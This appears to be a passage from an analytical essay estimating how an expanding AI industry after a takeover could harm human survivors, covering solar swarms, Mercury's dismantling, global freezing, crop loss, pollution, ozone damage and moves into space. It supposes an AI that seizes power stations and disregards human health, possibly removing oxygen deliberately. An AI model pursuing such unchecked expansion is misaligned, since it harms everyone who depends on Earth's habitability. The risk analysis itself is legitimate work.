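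For a sphere just outside Earth's orbit, this infrared and the average sunlight add up to 1,361 + 340, or about 1,700 watts per square metre, five times what Earth receives now. By the fourth-root rule used for waste heat, a black planet with no atmosphere would warm from 278 K to 416 K, a rise of 138 °C. The rise falls quickly with distance:

| Radius of the complete sphere | Infrared added per square metre of Earth | Warming of a black planet |
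|---|---|---|
| 1 AU (just outside Earth's orbit) | 1,361 W | 138 °C |
| 2.13 AU (between Mars and Jupiter) | 300 W | 48 °C |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter's orbit) | 50 W | 10 °C |
| 9.5 AU (Saturn's orbit) | 15 W | 3 °C |

Earth's climate feedbacks would add to these figures. A complete sphere of collectors anywhere within about 4.8 AU of the Sun would add roughly 60 watts per square metre or more, which is enough to cause a runaway greenhouse effect according to Goldblatt and Watson's limit.

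In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) asks whether people could build a sphere from solar panels without ruining Earth. He balances the energy the panels absorb against the energy they radiate, and tells pv magazine that all the relevant questions can be answered using conservation of energy. The panels need a black coating to keep them cool enough to work. In the design pv magazine describes, the panels are a grey body, which absorbs only part of the radiation that hits it, attached to an outer black body that sheds heat. A sphere at 1 AU would run at about 400 K and turn at most 25% of the sunlight into electricity.

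Peters concludes that only a sphere reaching beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth continue while keeping the panels cool enough, and that even this would make Earth warmer. His example is a partial sphere at 2.13 AU that would warm Earth by less than 3 °C. Its panels would cover 22% of a full sphere and produce electricity equal to 4% of the Sun's output, or 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts. They would intercept several times that much light.

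News coverage of the paper gave a much larger figure, but the accounts disagree about which swarm it applies to. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* says that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 °C. Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) gives the same warming for a complete swarm inside it. Universe Today is correct. The calculation for a sphere just outside Earth's orbit gives 138 °C of warming, and the sphere would be at 394 K, close to the 400 K that pv magazine reports. A swarm inside Earth's orbit couldn't warm the planet that much unless it aimed its heat at Earth, because a swarm that radiates evenly can't send Earth more energy than the Sun already does.

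A complete sphere at 2.13 AU, though, would cause about a third as much warming. The 3 °C for the partial swarm depends on how its panels radiate. If they radiated equally from both faces, the same simple balance would give 6 or 7 °C. Peters's lower figure makes sense if the black outer face sheds most of the heat, away from Earth. This design reduces the warming only while the swarm has gaps. In a complete sphere, infrared reflected off one inner face would hit another, until radiation at the sphere's own temperature filled the interior, whatever the coating.

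An indifferent AI would have little reason to build so far out. The partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Collectors at Mercury's distance get about 30 times as much light per square metre, so they need about a thirtieth of the area. Ordinary solar cells would be too hot there, so the AI would have to use heat engines or something else that tolerates the heat.

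### Taking Mercury apart

The usual timetable for a swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which found that a civilization would need about six hours of the Sun's output to launch probes to other galaxies. To collect that energy, the civilization would dismantle Mercury and turn it into mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight collected reaches the planet as usable power and that a tenth of this power is used to launch material into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors. Turning it into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

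By these figures, a square kilometre of collectors in full sun powers the launch of enough material in five years to make nearly 700 square kilometres more. That amounts to a doubling every six or seven months, within the range that Binder estimates for an industry on Earth with improved methods. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Turning the last of the material into collectors would then take up to five more years.

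People on Earth would notice almost nothing for most of the time the swarm of solar collectors was being built. If the swarm doubled every six or seven months, it would go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half years.

The calculation is meant to show what physics allows, but it leaves out how much the power sent to Mercury would heat the planet, as the blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. If the Sun's entire output arrived there and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Rock melts at around 2,000 K and boils by about 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K. The AI would therefore have to limit the power. If half of the power lifted material and half became heat, dismantling the planet would take about 50 years with the surface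 at 4,000 K and about 850 years at 2,000 K.

This is a good objection to taking Mercury apart in 31 years, but it doesn't give survivors much reason to expect centuries of daylight. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the weight of their collectors from the planet's mass and get 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to half a millimetre of iron. They say that this is ample, and that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame would be a likelier design. If a collector weighed 100 grams per square metre, as Binder's solar film does, a complete swarm would need little more than 1% of Mercury. Even at 2,000 K, lifting that much would take about 18 years, and lifting enough to block a tenth of the sunlight would take about two.

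The blogger also suggests mining asteroids, which are easier to launch from and shed heat more easily because they are scattered. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but it could still supply enough collectors, at 100 grams per square metre, to cover more than half of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. The main uncertainty is whether machines can run such a supply chain in space without help from Earth, and nobody has yet built even a small version.

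A finished swarm needs constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates the time before an average collector is hit as

t ≈ P/(2πF)

for a thick swarm with random orbits, where P is the time it takes to go around the Sun and F is the share of the sphere covered. For a full swarm at 1 AU this is about two months. The fragments then hit other collectors, and the resulting cascade could destroy the swarm within days. If the orbits are orderly, the collectors don't start colliding until something disturbs them, and Lacki finds that the pull of planets could take millions of years to make orbits cross. Breaking the collectors up wouldn't bring back full daylight immediately either, since dust blocks more light than the same weight of solid plate, at least until sunlight pushes the finest grains away.

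### How much dimming leads to global ice

If the swarm's heat misses Earth, a small loss of light is enough to freeze the planet. Cooling spreads ice, which reflects more sunlight than water and so causes more cooling. Past some point, this continues until the sea is frozen to the equator, a state climate scientists call a snowball Earth. *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019) puts the average temperature in this state at around 220 K, or −53 °C.

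In *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, Voigt and Marotzke (2009) suddenly reduced the sunlight in a model of the atmosphere and ocean with today's continents. The tipping point for Earth to freeze over was between 91% and 94% of present sunlight. In the model Obase, Kodama and colleagues (2026) used in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth*, Earth froze over at 94%. Losing 6% to 9% of present sunlight would therefore be enough to freeze Earth over.

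Earth is harder to freeze in some climate models. In two of them, with sunlight at 94% of its present level, Earth becomes a snowball only when carbon dioxide falls below 100 parts per million, less than a quarter of today's level. If an AI had burned much of the world's coal, the added carbon dioxide might let Earth lose several per cent more sunlight before it froze. But if the AI's industry doubled every year, even twice the tolerance would delay the freeze by only one year.

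The tipping point applies when Earth loses sunlight and gets no heat from the swarm in return. If a swarm blocked 6% of the light and spread its heat evenly, Earth would cool by about 0.6 °C according to the simple formula, far too little to start a snowball Earth.

### How fast land and sea would cool

Obase and colleagues' model took about 1,300 years to freeze over after the sunlight dropped, because the loss was only just large enough to cause freezing and the ocean holds a lot of heat. A larger loss freezes the ocean much faster. In *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, Marotzke and Botzet (2007) reduced sunlight almost to zero, and ice covered the whole ocean within 15 years. It stayed frozen when they restored today's sunlight, so a swarm could end Earth's habitability even if it lasted only a couple of decades.

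Land would be cold long before that. Without sunlight, the air would cool by about 2 °C a day at first, and places far from the sea would go from 15 °C to freezing in roughly a week. The top 100 metres of the ocean would cool by only about 2 °C a month, which would keep coasts and islands milder for most of a year. Once sea ice formed, it would cut the air off from the warmer water below, and coasts would become as cold as the interior.

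The upper-ocean model used earlier for waste heat also gives the cooling from a partial loss of sunlight. If Earth suddenly lost 10% of its sunlight and received no heat from the swarm, the sea surface would be about 2.4 °C cooler after one year and 9 °C cooler after five. Land would cool more. A loss of 3% would eventually cool the planet by about 5 °C, as much as it cooled in the last ice age.

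### What dimming does to harvests

Farming would fail well before the oceans froze. The best evidence comes from research on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight for years. Researchers have simulated six such scenarios with climate, crop and fishery models. The smallest, with 5 million tons of soot, reduces the calories from the world's main crops by 7% over the first five years. The loss is 50% with 47 million tons, and about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 million tons, after a war between the United States and Russia.

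Much of the damage comes from cold, which slows crops so they don't ripen in time. The worst losses are in the far north, while Australia still grows a lot of wheat in the heaviest scenario. Fishing holds up better than farming because the sea cools less and plankton growth falls by only 37% at worst, but wild fish supply just 0.5% of the world's calories. In the heaviest scenario, more than five billion people would starve by the end of the second year, assuming countries stop trading food.

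A swarm that blocked 10% of sunlight and sent its heat elsewhere would cool farmland into the range of the heaviest soot scenario within about five years. The cooling would last longer than it does with soot, which falls out of the air over roughly a decade, because a working swarm would stay in place. But the swarm would darken the sky much less than that much soot does, so crops in the warmest places might last somewhat longer than the comparison suggests. Once the sea had cooled, harvests would be poor with a loss of about 3% of sunlight and close to zero over most of the world with a loss of 6 to 10%.

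If the swarm's heat reached Earth, lack of light would be the main problem, and people could survive losing far more of it. Greenhouse growers estimate that 1% less light reduces their yield by 0.5 to 1%. By that rule, blocking half the sunlight would reduce the harvest by a quarter to a half, and the 5 °C of cooling would reduce it further. If 90% were blocked, Earth would still average about 6 °C, but noon on a clear day would be as dim as noon under heavy cloud. Moss and some leafy plants would grow, but grain would probably not ripen, because a crop leaf needs about 1% of full sunlight just to replace the sugar it burns, and the plant also has to feed its roots and fill its seeds.

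The difference between 10% and 90% would be large for a farmer, but it is small for an AI because a swarm that doubles every year goes from 10% to 90% in a little over three years.

The crop models can't be used to estimate how many survivors of a takeover would die, because they start from nearly seven billion people. If only a twentieth of that number were alive, a tenth of today's crops would be more than enough to feed them. But the models also assume that farmers still have the means to work the land, and these survivors would have no fuel, fertilizer or fresh seed from abroad.

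### Food without sunlight

Survivors would eat stored food first. The world keeps roughly 900 million tons of grain between harvests, enough to feed everyone for about six months. It would last a tenth of today's population five years, if they could reach it and keep it dry and free of rats. Livestock would add some months of meat, and fish would last for a while after the plankton died.

After that, people would need food that doesn't depend on living plants. Researchers who study disasters that block the Sun have looked at several options, which differ mainly in how much industry they need.

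Mushrooms need the least light, since they grow on dead wood and straw in the dark. A kilogram of dry straw yields at most about a kilogram of fresh oyster mushrooms, which contains around 300 kilocalories. An adult living on nothing else would have to eat 7 kilograms a day, which isn't possible for long. The world's land plants contain hundreds of billions of tons of wood, enough to grow mushrooms for a small population for thousands of years. But on an Earth kept at 5 °C by infrared from a swarm of collectors, most of the dead wood would rot within decades. On a frozen Earth it wouldn't rot, but people would need to burn much of it for warmth.

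Cattle and other grazing animals can eat dead leaves and some treated straw, and would turn a small part of it into milk and meat. Factories can also break wood down into sugar with acid or enzymes. This gives far more calories per ton than mushrooms do, but it takes tanks, chemicals and heat.

Bacteria that feed on natural gas are another source of food, and companies already sell them as protein for animal feed. Other bacteria live on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water. They turn perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the electricity into food, so feeding one person, who needs about 100 watts of food energy, would take 500 to 1,000 watts. Growing crops under lamps is much less efficient. If the lamps turn half their electricity into light and the plants store 5% of that light, half of it in edible parts, each person would need about 8,000 watts, more than three times the average person's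 total energy use today.

A nuclear reactor supplying a gigawatt could feed one or two million people by growing hydrogen-eating bacteria for food, or about 125,000 by lighting crops with lamps. Survivors who still had a working power station, steel tanks and the people to run them could in principle live on a planet with no daylight, but in most versions of the scenario the AI has taken the power stations. Survivors with only hand tools could make their stored food last longer by eating mushrooms and the meat of animals fed on dead plants, but neither would replace a harvest.

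## Changes to the air and the oceans

An industry on Earth would alter the air years before a swarm near the Sun could dim daylight. Burning fuel adds carbon dioxide and uses oxygen. Smelters and chemical works release poisons, and rockets leave soot and metal in the upper atmosphere. The danger to survivors depends on how much of each substance the air or sea already holds, how fast industry changes that amount, and the level at which people, crops or fish begin to suffer.

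### Carbon dioxide

The world's reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about 1,000 billion tons of carbon. Poorer and less certain deposits bring the total to at least 7,500 billion. People now burn about 10 billion tons a year. If an industry doubled that amount every year, it would burn through the reserves in about six years and all 7,500 billion tons in about nine.

Every 2.12 billion tons of carbon that stays in the air raises the carbon dioxide level by one part per million (ppm). The level is now about 430 ppm, up from 280 before the industrial age. Forests and oceans absorb about half of what people emit, but they take decades to do it. If emissions doubled every year, roughly nine-tenths of the carbon would still be in the air when the fuel ran out.

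| | After burning 1,000 billion tons | After burning 7,500 billion tons |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 850 ppm | 3,600 ppm |
| Eventual warming since 1800, if that level lasted | 5 °C | 11 °C |
| pH of surface seawater (about 8.05 today) | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Share of the air's oxygen used | 0.2% | 2% |

The warming figures assume 3 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. They are somewhat too high, because the sea would absorb some of the gas while the planet warmed. For the smaller amount of carbon dioxide, the peak would probably be nearer 3 °C. Under the upper-ocean model used for waste heat, there would be only about 2 °C of further warming by the end of the ninth year.

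At 3,600 ppm, the added carbon dioxide would trap about 14 watts per square metre, as much as the waste heat from 350 times present energy use. An industry burning fuel at that rate would give off roughly the same amount again as heat. The carbon dioxide would keep trapping energy from sunlight after the machines stopped and their waste heat ended.

According to an article in Scientific American, ordinary climate change would not threaten extinction even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. This is probably right for carbon dioxide alone, but the article also points out that factories can make much stronger greenhouse gases in bulk. One of these is sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical switchgear and traps about 25,000 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Industry leaks around 9,000 tons of it a year. If an industry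 500 times larger leaked in proportion, the gas would trap only about 0.1 watts per square metre more each year. Trapping 10 watts per square metre would take nearly half a billion tons, which would be hard to release by accident, so this danger is more likely to come from a hostile AI than an indifferent one.

None of these levels of carbon dioxide would suffocate anyone. Many countries allow workers to breathe 5,000 ppm for an eight-hour day, and submarine crews live with several thousand for months. Some experiments have found that people make worse decisions above about 1,000 ppm, though others have found no effect. Headaches and laboured breathing begin at around 30,000 ppm, and US safety officials treat 40,000 as immediately dangerous. Raising the whole atmosphere to 40,000 ppm would take more than 80,000 billion tons of carbon. Even the fuels on Nachtrieb and Smith's much longer list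 contain only about 16,000 billion tons, enough for roughly 7,000 ppm. The danger would be greater in a crowded cellar sealed against heat or smoke, where survivors' breathing would add carbon dioxide to air that already contained a lot of it.

The surface of the sea takes up carbon dioxide within about a year and becomes more acidic. A fall of one unit in pH means ten times the acidity. At a pH of 7.8, polar water begins to dissolve aragonite, the mineral in corals and many shells, and at 7.2 almost all surface water would. Coastal survivors would lose oysters, mussels and reef fish first. Many other fish could cope with the acid but could still suffocate, because warm water holds less oxygen and mixes less with the water below. This could happen while the air remained breathable, since the entire ocean contains less than 1% as much oxygen as the air does. The ocean has already lost about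 2% of its oxygen since 1960.

### Oxygen

In Critch's production web scenario, the air's oxygen is one of the resources that gradually run out. The air holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it. According to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fossil-fuel burning used 9.17 × 10¹⁴ moles of oxygen in 2005, or about 2.9 × 10¹³ kilograms. The air's oxygen would last about 40,000 years at that rate.

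The fuel would run out long before the oxygen did. Burning a ton of carbon takes 2.7 tons of oxygen, plus a little for the hydrogen in the fuel, so burning all 7,500 billion tons would use about 2% of the oxygen supply. For someone at sea level, that loss would be like moving to a hill 170 metres high. People live permanently at 5,000 metres in Peru, where each breath contains about half as much oxygen as at the coast.

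*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* makes a more alarming projection. It fits a parabola to measurements of the slight decline in oxygen so far, then extends the curve down to the lowest level that people could probably tolerate. But a parabola keeps getting steeper, as though the supply of things to burn were unlimited. Critch's claim about oxygen is wrong for any industry that merely burns fuel, however large it grows.

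Killing the world's plants would not use up the oxygen either. Plants release oxygen, but animals, fungi and microbes consume nearly all of it when they eat and decompose the plants. If photosynthesis stopped, decay would use oxygen only until the dead matter was gone. Vegetation and soil hold perhaps 2,500 billion tons of carbon, so burning or rotting all of it would use about 0.6% of the oxygen in the air. After that, the weathering of rock would be the main process removing oxygen, and it would take millions of years to use up the rest.

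The remaining possibility is that an AI removes oxygen deliberately, which some people discussing AI risk have suggested it would do to stop its machines from rusting. Liquefying oxygen from the air takes roughly 2 megajoules per kilogram, so liquefying half the oxygen in the atmosphere would take the full output of a one-petawatt industry for 38 years. The liquid would cover all the world's land to a depth of 3.5 metres, and it would boil away unless the AI kept it below −183 °C. Launching it into space instead would take a 10-petawatt industry about 120 years, even with perfectly efficient rockets.

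Basalt could also absorb oxygen from the air, since much of its iron can still bind more, but absorbing one ton of oxygen takes about 90 tons of rock. Removing half the oxygen in the air this way would require crushing a layer of basalt 120 metres thick, with an area equal to all the world's land. Letting refined iron rust would remove no oxygen overall, because refining the ore releases as much as rusting takes up.

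Preventing corrosion is also a weak motive for removing oxygen from the air. Corrosion costs today's economy about 3% of its output. If a one-petawatt industry used 3% of its power to remove oxygen, it would need about 1,300 years to liquefy half, and the remaining half would still rust steel. Paint, zinc and dry buildings would protect steel with far fewer resources, and machines on the Moon need no such protection. An industry of 10 petawatts or more could remove the oxygen within decades if it had a stronger reason. Survivors would then become unable to make fires before they became unable to breathe, since most fuels stop burning once about a third of the oxygen has gone.

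### Sulphur, metals and other poisons

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, pollution poisons people but doesn't harm machines, though some real pollutants damage both. Acid gases corrode steel and circuit boards, and dust dims solar panels. An AI would have its own reasons to limit these pollutants, at least near its equipment, but not to keep mercury out of fish.

Sulphur could do more harm than any other pollutant in the first few years. Coal is about 1% sulphur, and people burn nearly 9 billion tons of coal a year. An industry that burned 50 times as much without filters would release about 9 billion tons of sulphur dioxide annually. That is more than 70 times the amount released by the 1783 Laki eruption in Iceland, which emitted around 120 million tons in eight months. Fluorine from the same eruption poisoned the grass, and more than half of the island's livestock died. About a fifth of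 its people then died, mostly from hunger.

Coal smoke kills directly where the air is still. Five days of smoke in London in December 1952 killed at least 4,000 people and probably about 12,000. Farther away, the sulphur comes down as acid rain. Spread evenly over the planet, 9 billion tons of sulphur dioxide would deposit nearly 90 kilograms of sulphur per hectare each year. In the 1980s the Ore Mountains, between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, received around 100 kilograms per hectare each year, and hillsides of spruce died. Farmers can neutralise acid soil with crushed limestone, but survivors would have to quarry and spread it by hand.

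Switching to solar power wouldn't end sulphur dioxide emissions, because copper and nickel come mostly from sulphide ores. Smelting a ton of copper can release two tons of the gas. At that rate, smelting the copper for one petawatt of Binder's solar power system would produce about 1.8 billion tons, or 15 times as much as the Laki eruption released. The AI could capture the gas and make sulphuric acid, which is useful for leaching metal from ore, but it might well end up with far more acid than it needed.

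Sulphur dioxide from burning coal would also temporarily offset some of the warming. The gas turns into fine droplets that reflect sunlight but stay in the lower air for only a week or two. If the AI burned coal while its industry doubled several times and then switched to a cleaner energy source, the cooling would disappear within weeks, but nearly all the carbon dioxide would remain.

Metals take longer to reach people and are harder to notice. At Minamata in Japan, a chemical factory discharged mercury into a bay for more than 30 years. Microbes turned some of it into methylmercury, which built up in fish. Officials have recognised more than 2,000 people as victims of the poisoning. Human activity now puts about 2,200 tons of mercury into the air each year. At 50 times that rate, fish near the factories would probably become dangerous to eat within a few years, and fish in the open ocean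 over decades. Survivors who had turned to fishing because panels covered their fields would be the most exposed, and they would have no laboratory to test the fish.

Persistent chemicals act even more slowly. Manufacturers made only about 1.3 million tons of PCBs, a family of oily insulating fluids, before governments banned them. Decades later, the residues still weaken killer whales' immune systems and make it harder for them to breed. Rain in most of the world now contains traces of PFAS, a family of compounds used in non-stick coatings and chip factories. An industry that doubled every year could make more of such chemicals in a few years than people have made in a century. Survivors would likely have lower fertility and more disease over a generation, but heat or hunger would probably harm them sooner.

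Radioactive material could make land unusable much faster. A reactor that supplies a gigawatt of electricity for a year produces more caesium-137 than the Chernobyl accident released in 1986. Using all the uranium on Nachtrieb and Smith's list in ordinary reactors would produce about 90,000 times as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl released. If 3% of that escaped and settled evenly on land, the average contamination would exceed the level at which Soviet authorities closed areas to residents. Nearly all of it would stay in the spent fuel unless the AI was careless. The AI would have some reason to be careful, because radiation damages chips. But an ordinary chip survives perhaps ten times the dose that kills a person, so machines could keep working in places where nobody could live.

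### Rocket launches and the ozone layer

If the AI built in space, its rockets would pollute the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. SpaceX's launch plans give some idea of the effects. The US government has approved the company's proposal to put a million data-centre satellites in orbit (Michelman, 2026, *Government Approves SpaceX's Plan to Launch One Million Satellites*). Upkeep alone could take about ten flights a day of Starship, the company's largest rocket, according to Scientific American's *It's time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations*. *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* puts the total at up to 15,300 flights a year, compared with 324 orbital launches worldwide in 2025.

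*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell, Bannister and colleagues, 2025) simulated a smaller increase, to 884 and 2,040 launches a year. Average ozone over most of the world fell by 0.17% and 0.29% respectively. The damage came from chlorine, which solid-fuel boosters release, and from soot, which warms the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. *The impact of rocket-emitted chlorine on stratospheric ozone* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined chlorine alone. Multiplying the 2019 emissions by 10 reduced ozone by 0.04%, and multiplying them by 52 reduced it by 0.23%, so the loss grew in proportion to the chlorine.

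Other models find a smaller loss or a different cause. Barker, Marais and colleagues (2026), in *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions*, expect rockets to destroy 0.02% of the ozone by 2029, mainly through chlorine. Their estimate differs from that of Revell and colleagues mostly because the two studies assume different rocket emissions. Vliex, van 't Hoff and Dedoussi (2026), in *The Role of Propellant Type, Re-Entry, and Plume Reactions*, attribute about 88% of the ozone loss from 2022's flights to objects falling back to Earth. A falling object heats the air so much that nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides, which break down ozone. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each discarded object produces its own weight in nitrogen oxides.

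An AI could easily avoid the chlorine released by solid rocket boosters, which are a poor choice for a rocket that has to fly again the next day. Starship burns methane, which contains no chlorine. Re-entry is harder to avoid, because satellites in low orbits last only about five years. In the simulation by Vliex and colleagues, 4,900 tons of falling hardware destroyed about 0.03% of the ozone. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives Elon Musk's goal as one to ten million tons a year. If the loss grew in proportion, a million tons would destroy about 5% of the ozone layer and ten million about half. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the simulation, so it shows only that the loss could be serious.

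Burning satellites also leave alumina, a powder of aluminium oxide. Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues (2023), in *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*, found metals from spacecraft in about 10% of the particles they measured in the stratosphere. Revell and colleagues cite a simulation in which five million tons of alumina a year reduced ozone by 10%. Producing that much would take around seven million tons of satellites a year, if 40% of their weight was aluminium. But in a different simulation, with 10,000 tons of material re-entering a year, the particles slightly weakened the Antarctic ozone hole. According to the AIRL Working Group's *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026), scientists still have little data on where these particles go or what they do there.

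Barker and colleagues calculate that, ton for ton, soot from rockets initially traps over 500 times as much heat as soot released near the ground. Most of that heat stays high up, though, and the air below cools slightly because less sunlight gets through. Matching even the mildest of the nuclear winter scenarios, with 5 million tons of soot, would take roughly 600,000 launches a year with today's mix of rockets. The million-satellite plan would involve far fewer launches, although *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space* (Tangermann, 2026) reports an estimate that it would raise total launch emissions more than 150-fold.

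Factories on the ground could do more damage to ozone than any of these rockets. Barker and colleagues attribute a 2% ozone loss to regulated chemicals, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and expect a hundredth as much from spaceflight. CFC production peaked at about a million tons a year in the 1980s, before an international treaty phased them out. The treaty would not bind an AI. If it found CFCs convenient as coolants or solvents and released 50 times that peak, each year's output would eventually carry about twice as much chlorine into the stratosphere as is there now. But ammonia and carbon dioxide also work as coolants, so the AI might never use CFCs.

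A 5% loss of ozone would raise sunburning ultraviolet light by about 6%, and people could protect themselves with hats. Losing half the ozone would more than double this light. Survivors could still cover their skin and work at dusk, but their animals would go blind more often, and some crops and plankton would grow poorly.

### What would reach survivors first

The table lists these changes in rough order, assuming that industry doubles every year from its present size and is run without regard for human health.

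| Change | When it would start to do serious harm | What it would threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, acid gas and metals near mines and smelters | From the first year | Breathing and water |
| Mercury in fish | A few years near factories, decades in the open sea | Food |
| Acid rain over whole continents | Five or six years, if the AI burns coal without filters | Crops and fresh water |
| Warming and acid seas from carbon dioxide | Six to nine years, with the worst of the warming later | Food |
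| Ozone loss | Once millions of tons of hardware fall from orbit each year, or within a decade of large CFC releases | Food, skin and eyes |
| Carbon dioxide as a poison | Never with known fuels, except in sealed rooms | Breathing |
| Lack of oxygen | Never through burning, and only after decades of deliberate removal | Fire, then breathing |

Radioactive contamination has no fixed place in this order, because one neglected reactor or waste store could ruin a district at any time.

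Survivors could escape the earliest local pollution by moving upwind and upstream, but this would become harder as the smelters multiplied. If the AI built its solar panels on cropland first, they would cover the last of it at about the time acid rain spread over whole continents.

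## Whether the expansion would stop short, move into space or spare Earth

The harm from heat, solar panels and pollution would keep growing only if the AI kept expanding on Earth. It might slow down because heat also harms machines, or move most of its growth into space. It might also leave people enough of the planet to live on, if it cared about them a little or had something to gain from keeping them alive.

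### Machines on a hotter planet

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help regulate Earth's climate, thought that machines would protect the climate for their own sake. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings far more intelligent than people, which he called cyborgs, would soon succeed us. An extract, Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), argues that we need not fear them because, at least at first, they will need organic life to keep Earth cool. He told an interviewer for Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that their own interests would oblige them to help.

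Lovelock's limit was an average temperature of 47 °C. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he writes that an Earth that hot would go on warming irreversibly until it resembled Venus, and even silicon-based minds couldn't live there. Climate models differ on the figure, but in some of them a runaway greenhouse starts at an average below 50 °C.

Lovelock's limit, an average of 47 °C, would do little for the survivors. It is 32 °C above today's average, and 12 °C of warming would already endanger people over large parts of Earth. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's climate model, 12 °C of warming takes about 490 times present energy use and 32 °C takes close to 1,000 times. If an AI stopped just short of Lovelock's limit, energy use would therefore have roughly doubled after reaching the level that endangers people.

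Electronics also tolerate far more heat than people do. Manufacturers rate ordinary chips for air temperatures up to about 70 °C, and some car chips for up to 125 °C. NASA engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits at 500 °C for a year. Lithium batteries age quickly above about 45 °C, but an AI could bury or cool them.

Heat would still make the AI's industry less efficient. A chip that has to stay below 85 °C needs about twice as much airflow in air at 50 °C as in air at 15 °C. With 12 °C of warming, a power station using steam at 600 °C would lose about 2% of its output, and ordinary solar panels would lose about 5%. These losses would slow the AI's growth slightly. The AI would have a much stronger reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse, since its machines couldn't work on glowing ground, but the survivors would already be dying of heat by the time one began.

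Lovelock also overestimates how much the machines would need living things. Plants help to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but most of the long-term cooling takes hundreds of thousands of years. Killing them would affect the climate sooner. If all the carbon in vegetation and soil ended up in the air, it would trap about 7 watts per square metre, as much as the waste heat from 180 times present energy use. An AI already close to its heat limit would have some reason to avoid that. But The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that he expected the cyborgs to use geoengineering as well. If that worked well enough, they could keep the planet cool without forests.

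A sunshade is one way to offset the warming. A 10-petawatt industry gives off heat equal to about 8% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, so blocking 8% of the light would cancel the average warming. That would take about 12 million square kilometres of film between Earth and the Sun. At 100 grams per square metre, the film would weigh 1.2 billion tons. Rockets use roughly 500 megajoules of fuel per kilogram lifted into low orbit. Even if reaching the right position took twice that, the launches would take only a day or two of the industry's energy use. The shade would need extra weight to hold its position against the pressure of sunlight.

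Survivors might do well under such a shade for a while. Average temperatures would stay the same, and 8% less light would reduce harvests by less than a tenth. But an AI that shaded Earth for the sake of its machines would have no reason to stop at 8%, because each further cut in sunlight would make room for more industry. At about 120 petawatts, it would have to block all sunlight to keep the temperature steady. An industry that doubled every year would grow from 10 petawatts to 120 in about three and a half years.

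### Moving off the planet

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, expects heat to push industry into space. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that a fast-growing machine economy would soon reach physical limits, and that the hardest limit to engineer around is Earth's ability to shed waste heat. Computers don't need to be on Earth, and space has more sunlight and minerals. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat.

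But Earth would already be uncomfortable by the time Shulman considers it full. He imagines an economy that harvests 5 or 10% of the sunlight reaching the planet, enough for about a million watts per person. For today's population, that is 8 petawatts, or 400 times present energy use. Producing it all by fusion would eventually warm Earth by roughly 10 °C, while producing it with solar panels on the ground would take more than all the land, even with Binder's film. Shulman was describing an economy that people might still control, and they could choose to expand into space earlier. An AI would be under pressure to leave only when staying became a disadvantage to the AI itself.

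Companies are already planning to put computers in orbit. On 25 November 2026, the US cleared SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Six days later, the chip company Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space, according to Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX will install it in satellites called Starmind, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026). Griessel writes in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026) that the first orbital computing might arrive by 2027.

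According to Heffernan's *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026), the full million satellites could carry 175 gigawatts of computing. That is several times the power the world's data centres used in 2024, but less than 1% of the world's present energy use. Moving one petawatt of industry off the planet would take about 5,700 constellations of this size. The plans show that companies want to compute in space, but they are not evidence that anyone can mine, smelt or build chips there.

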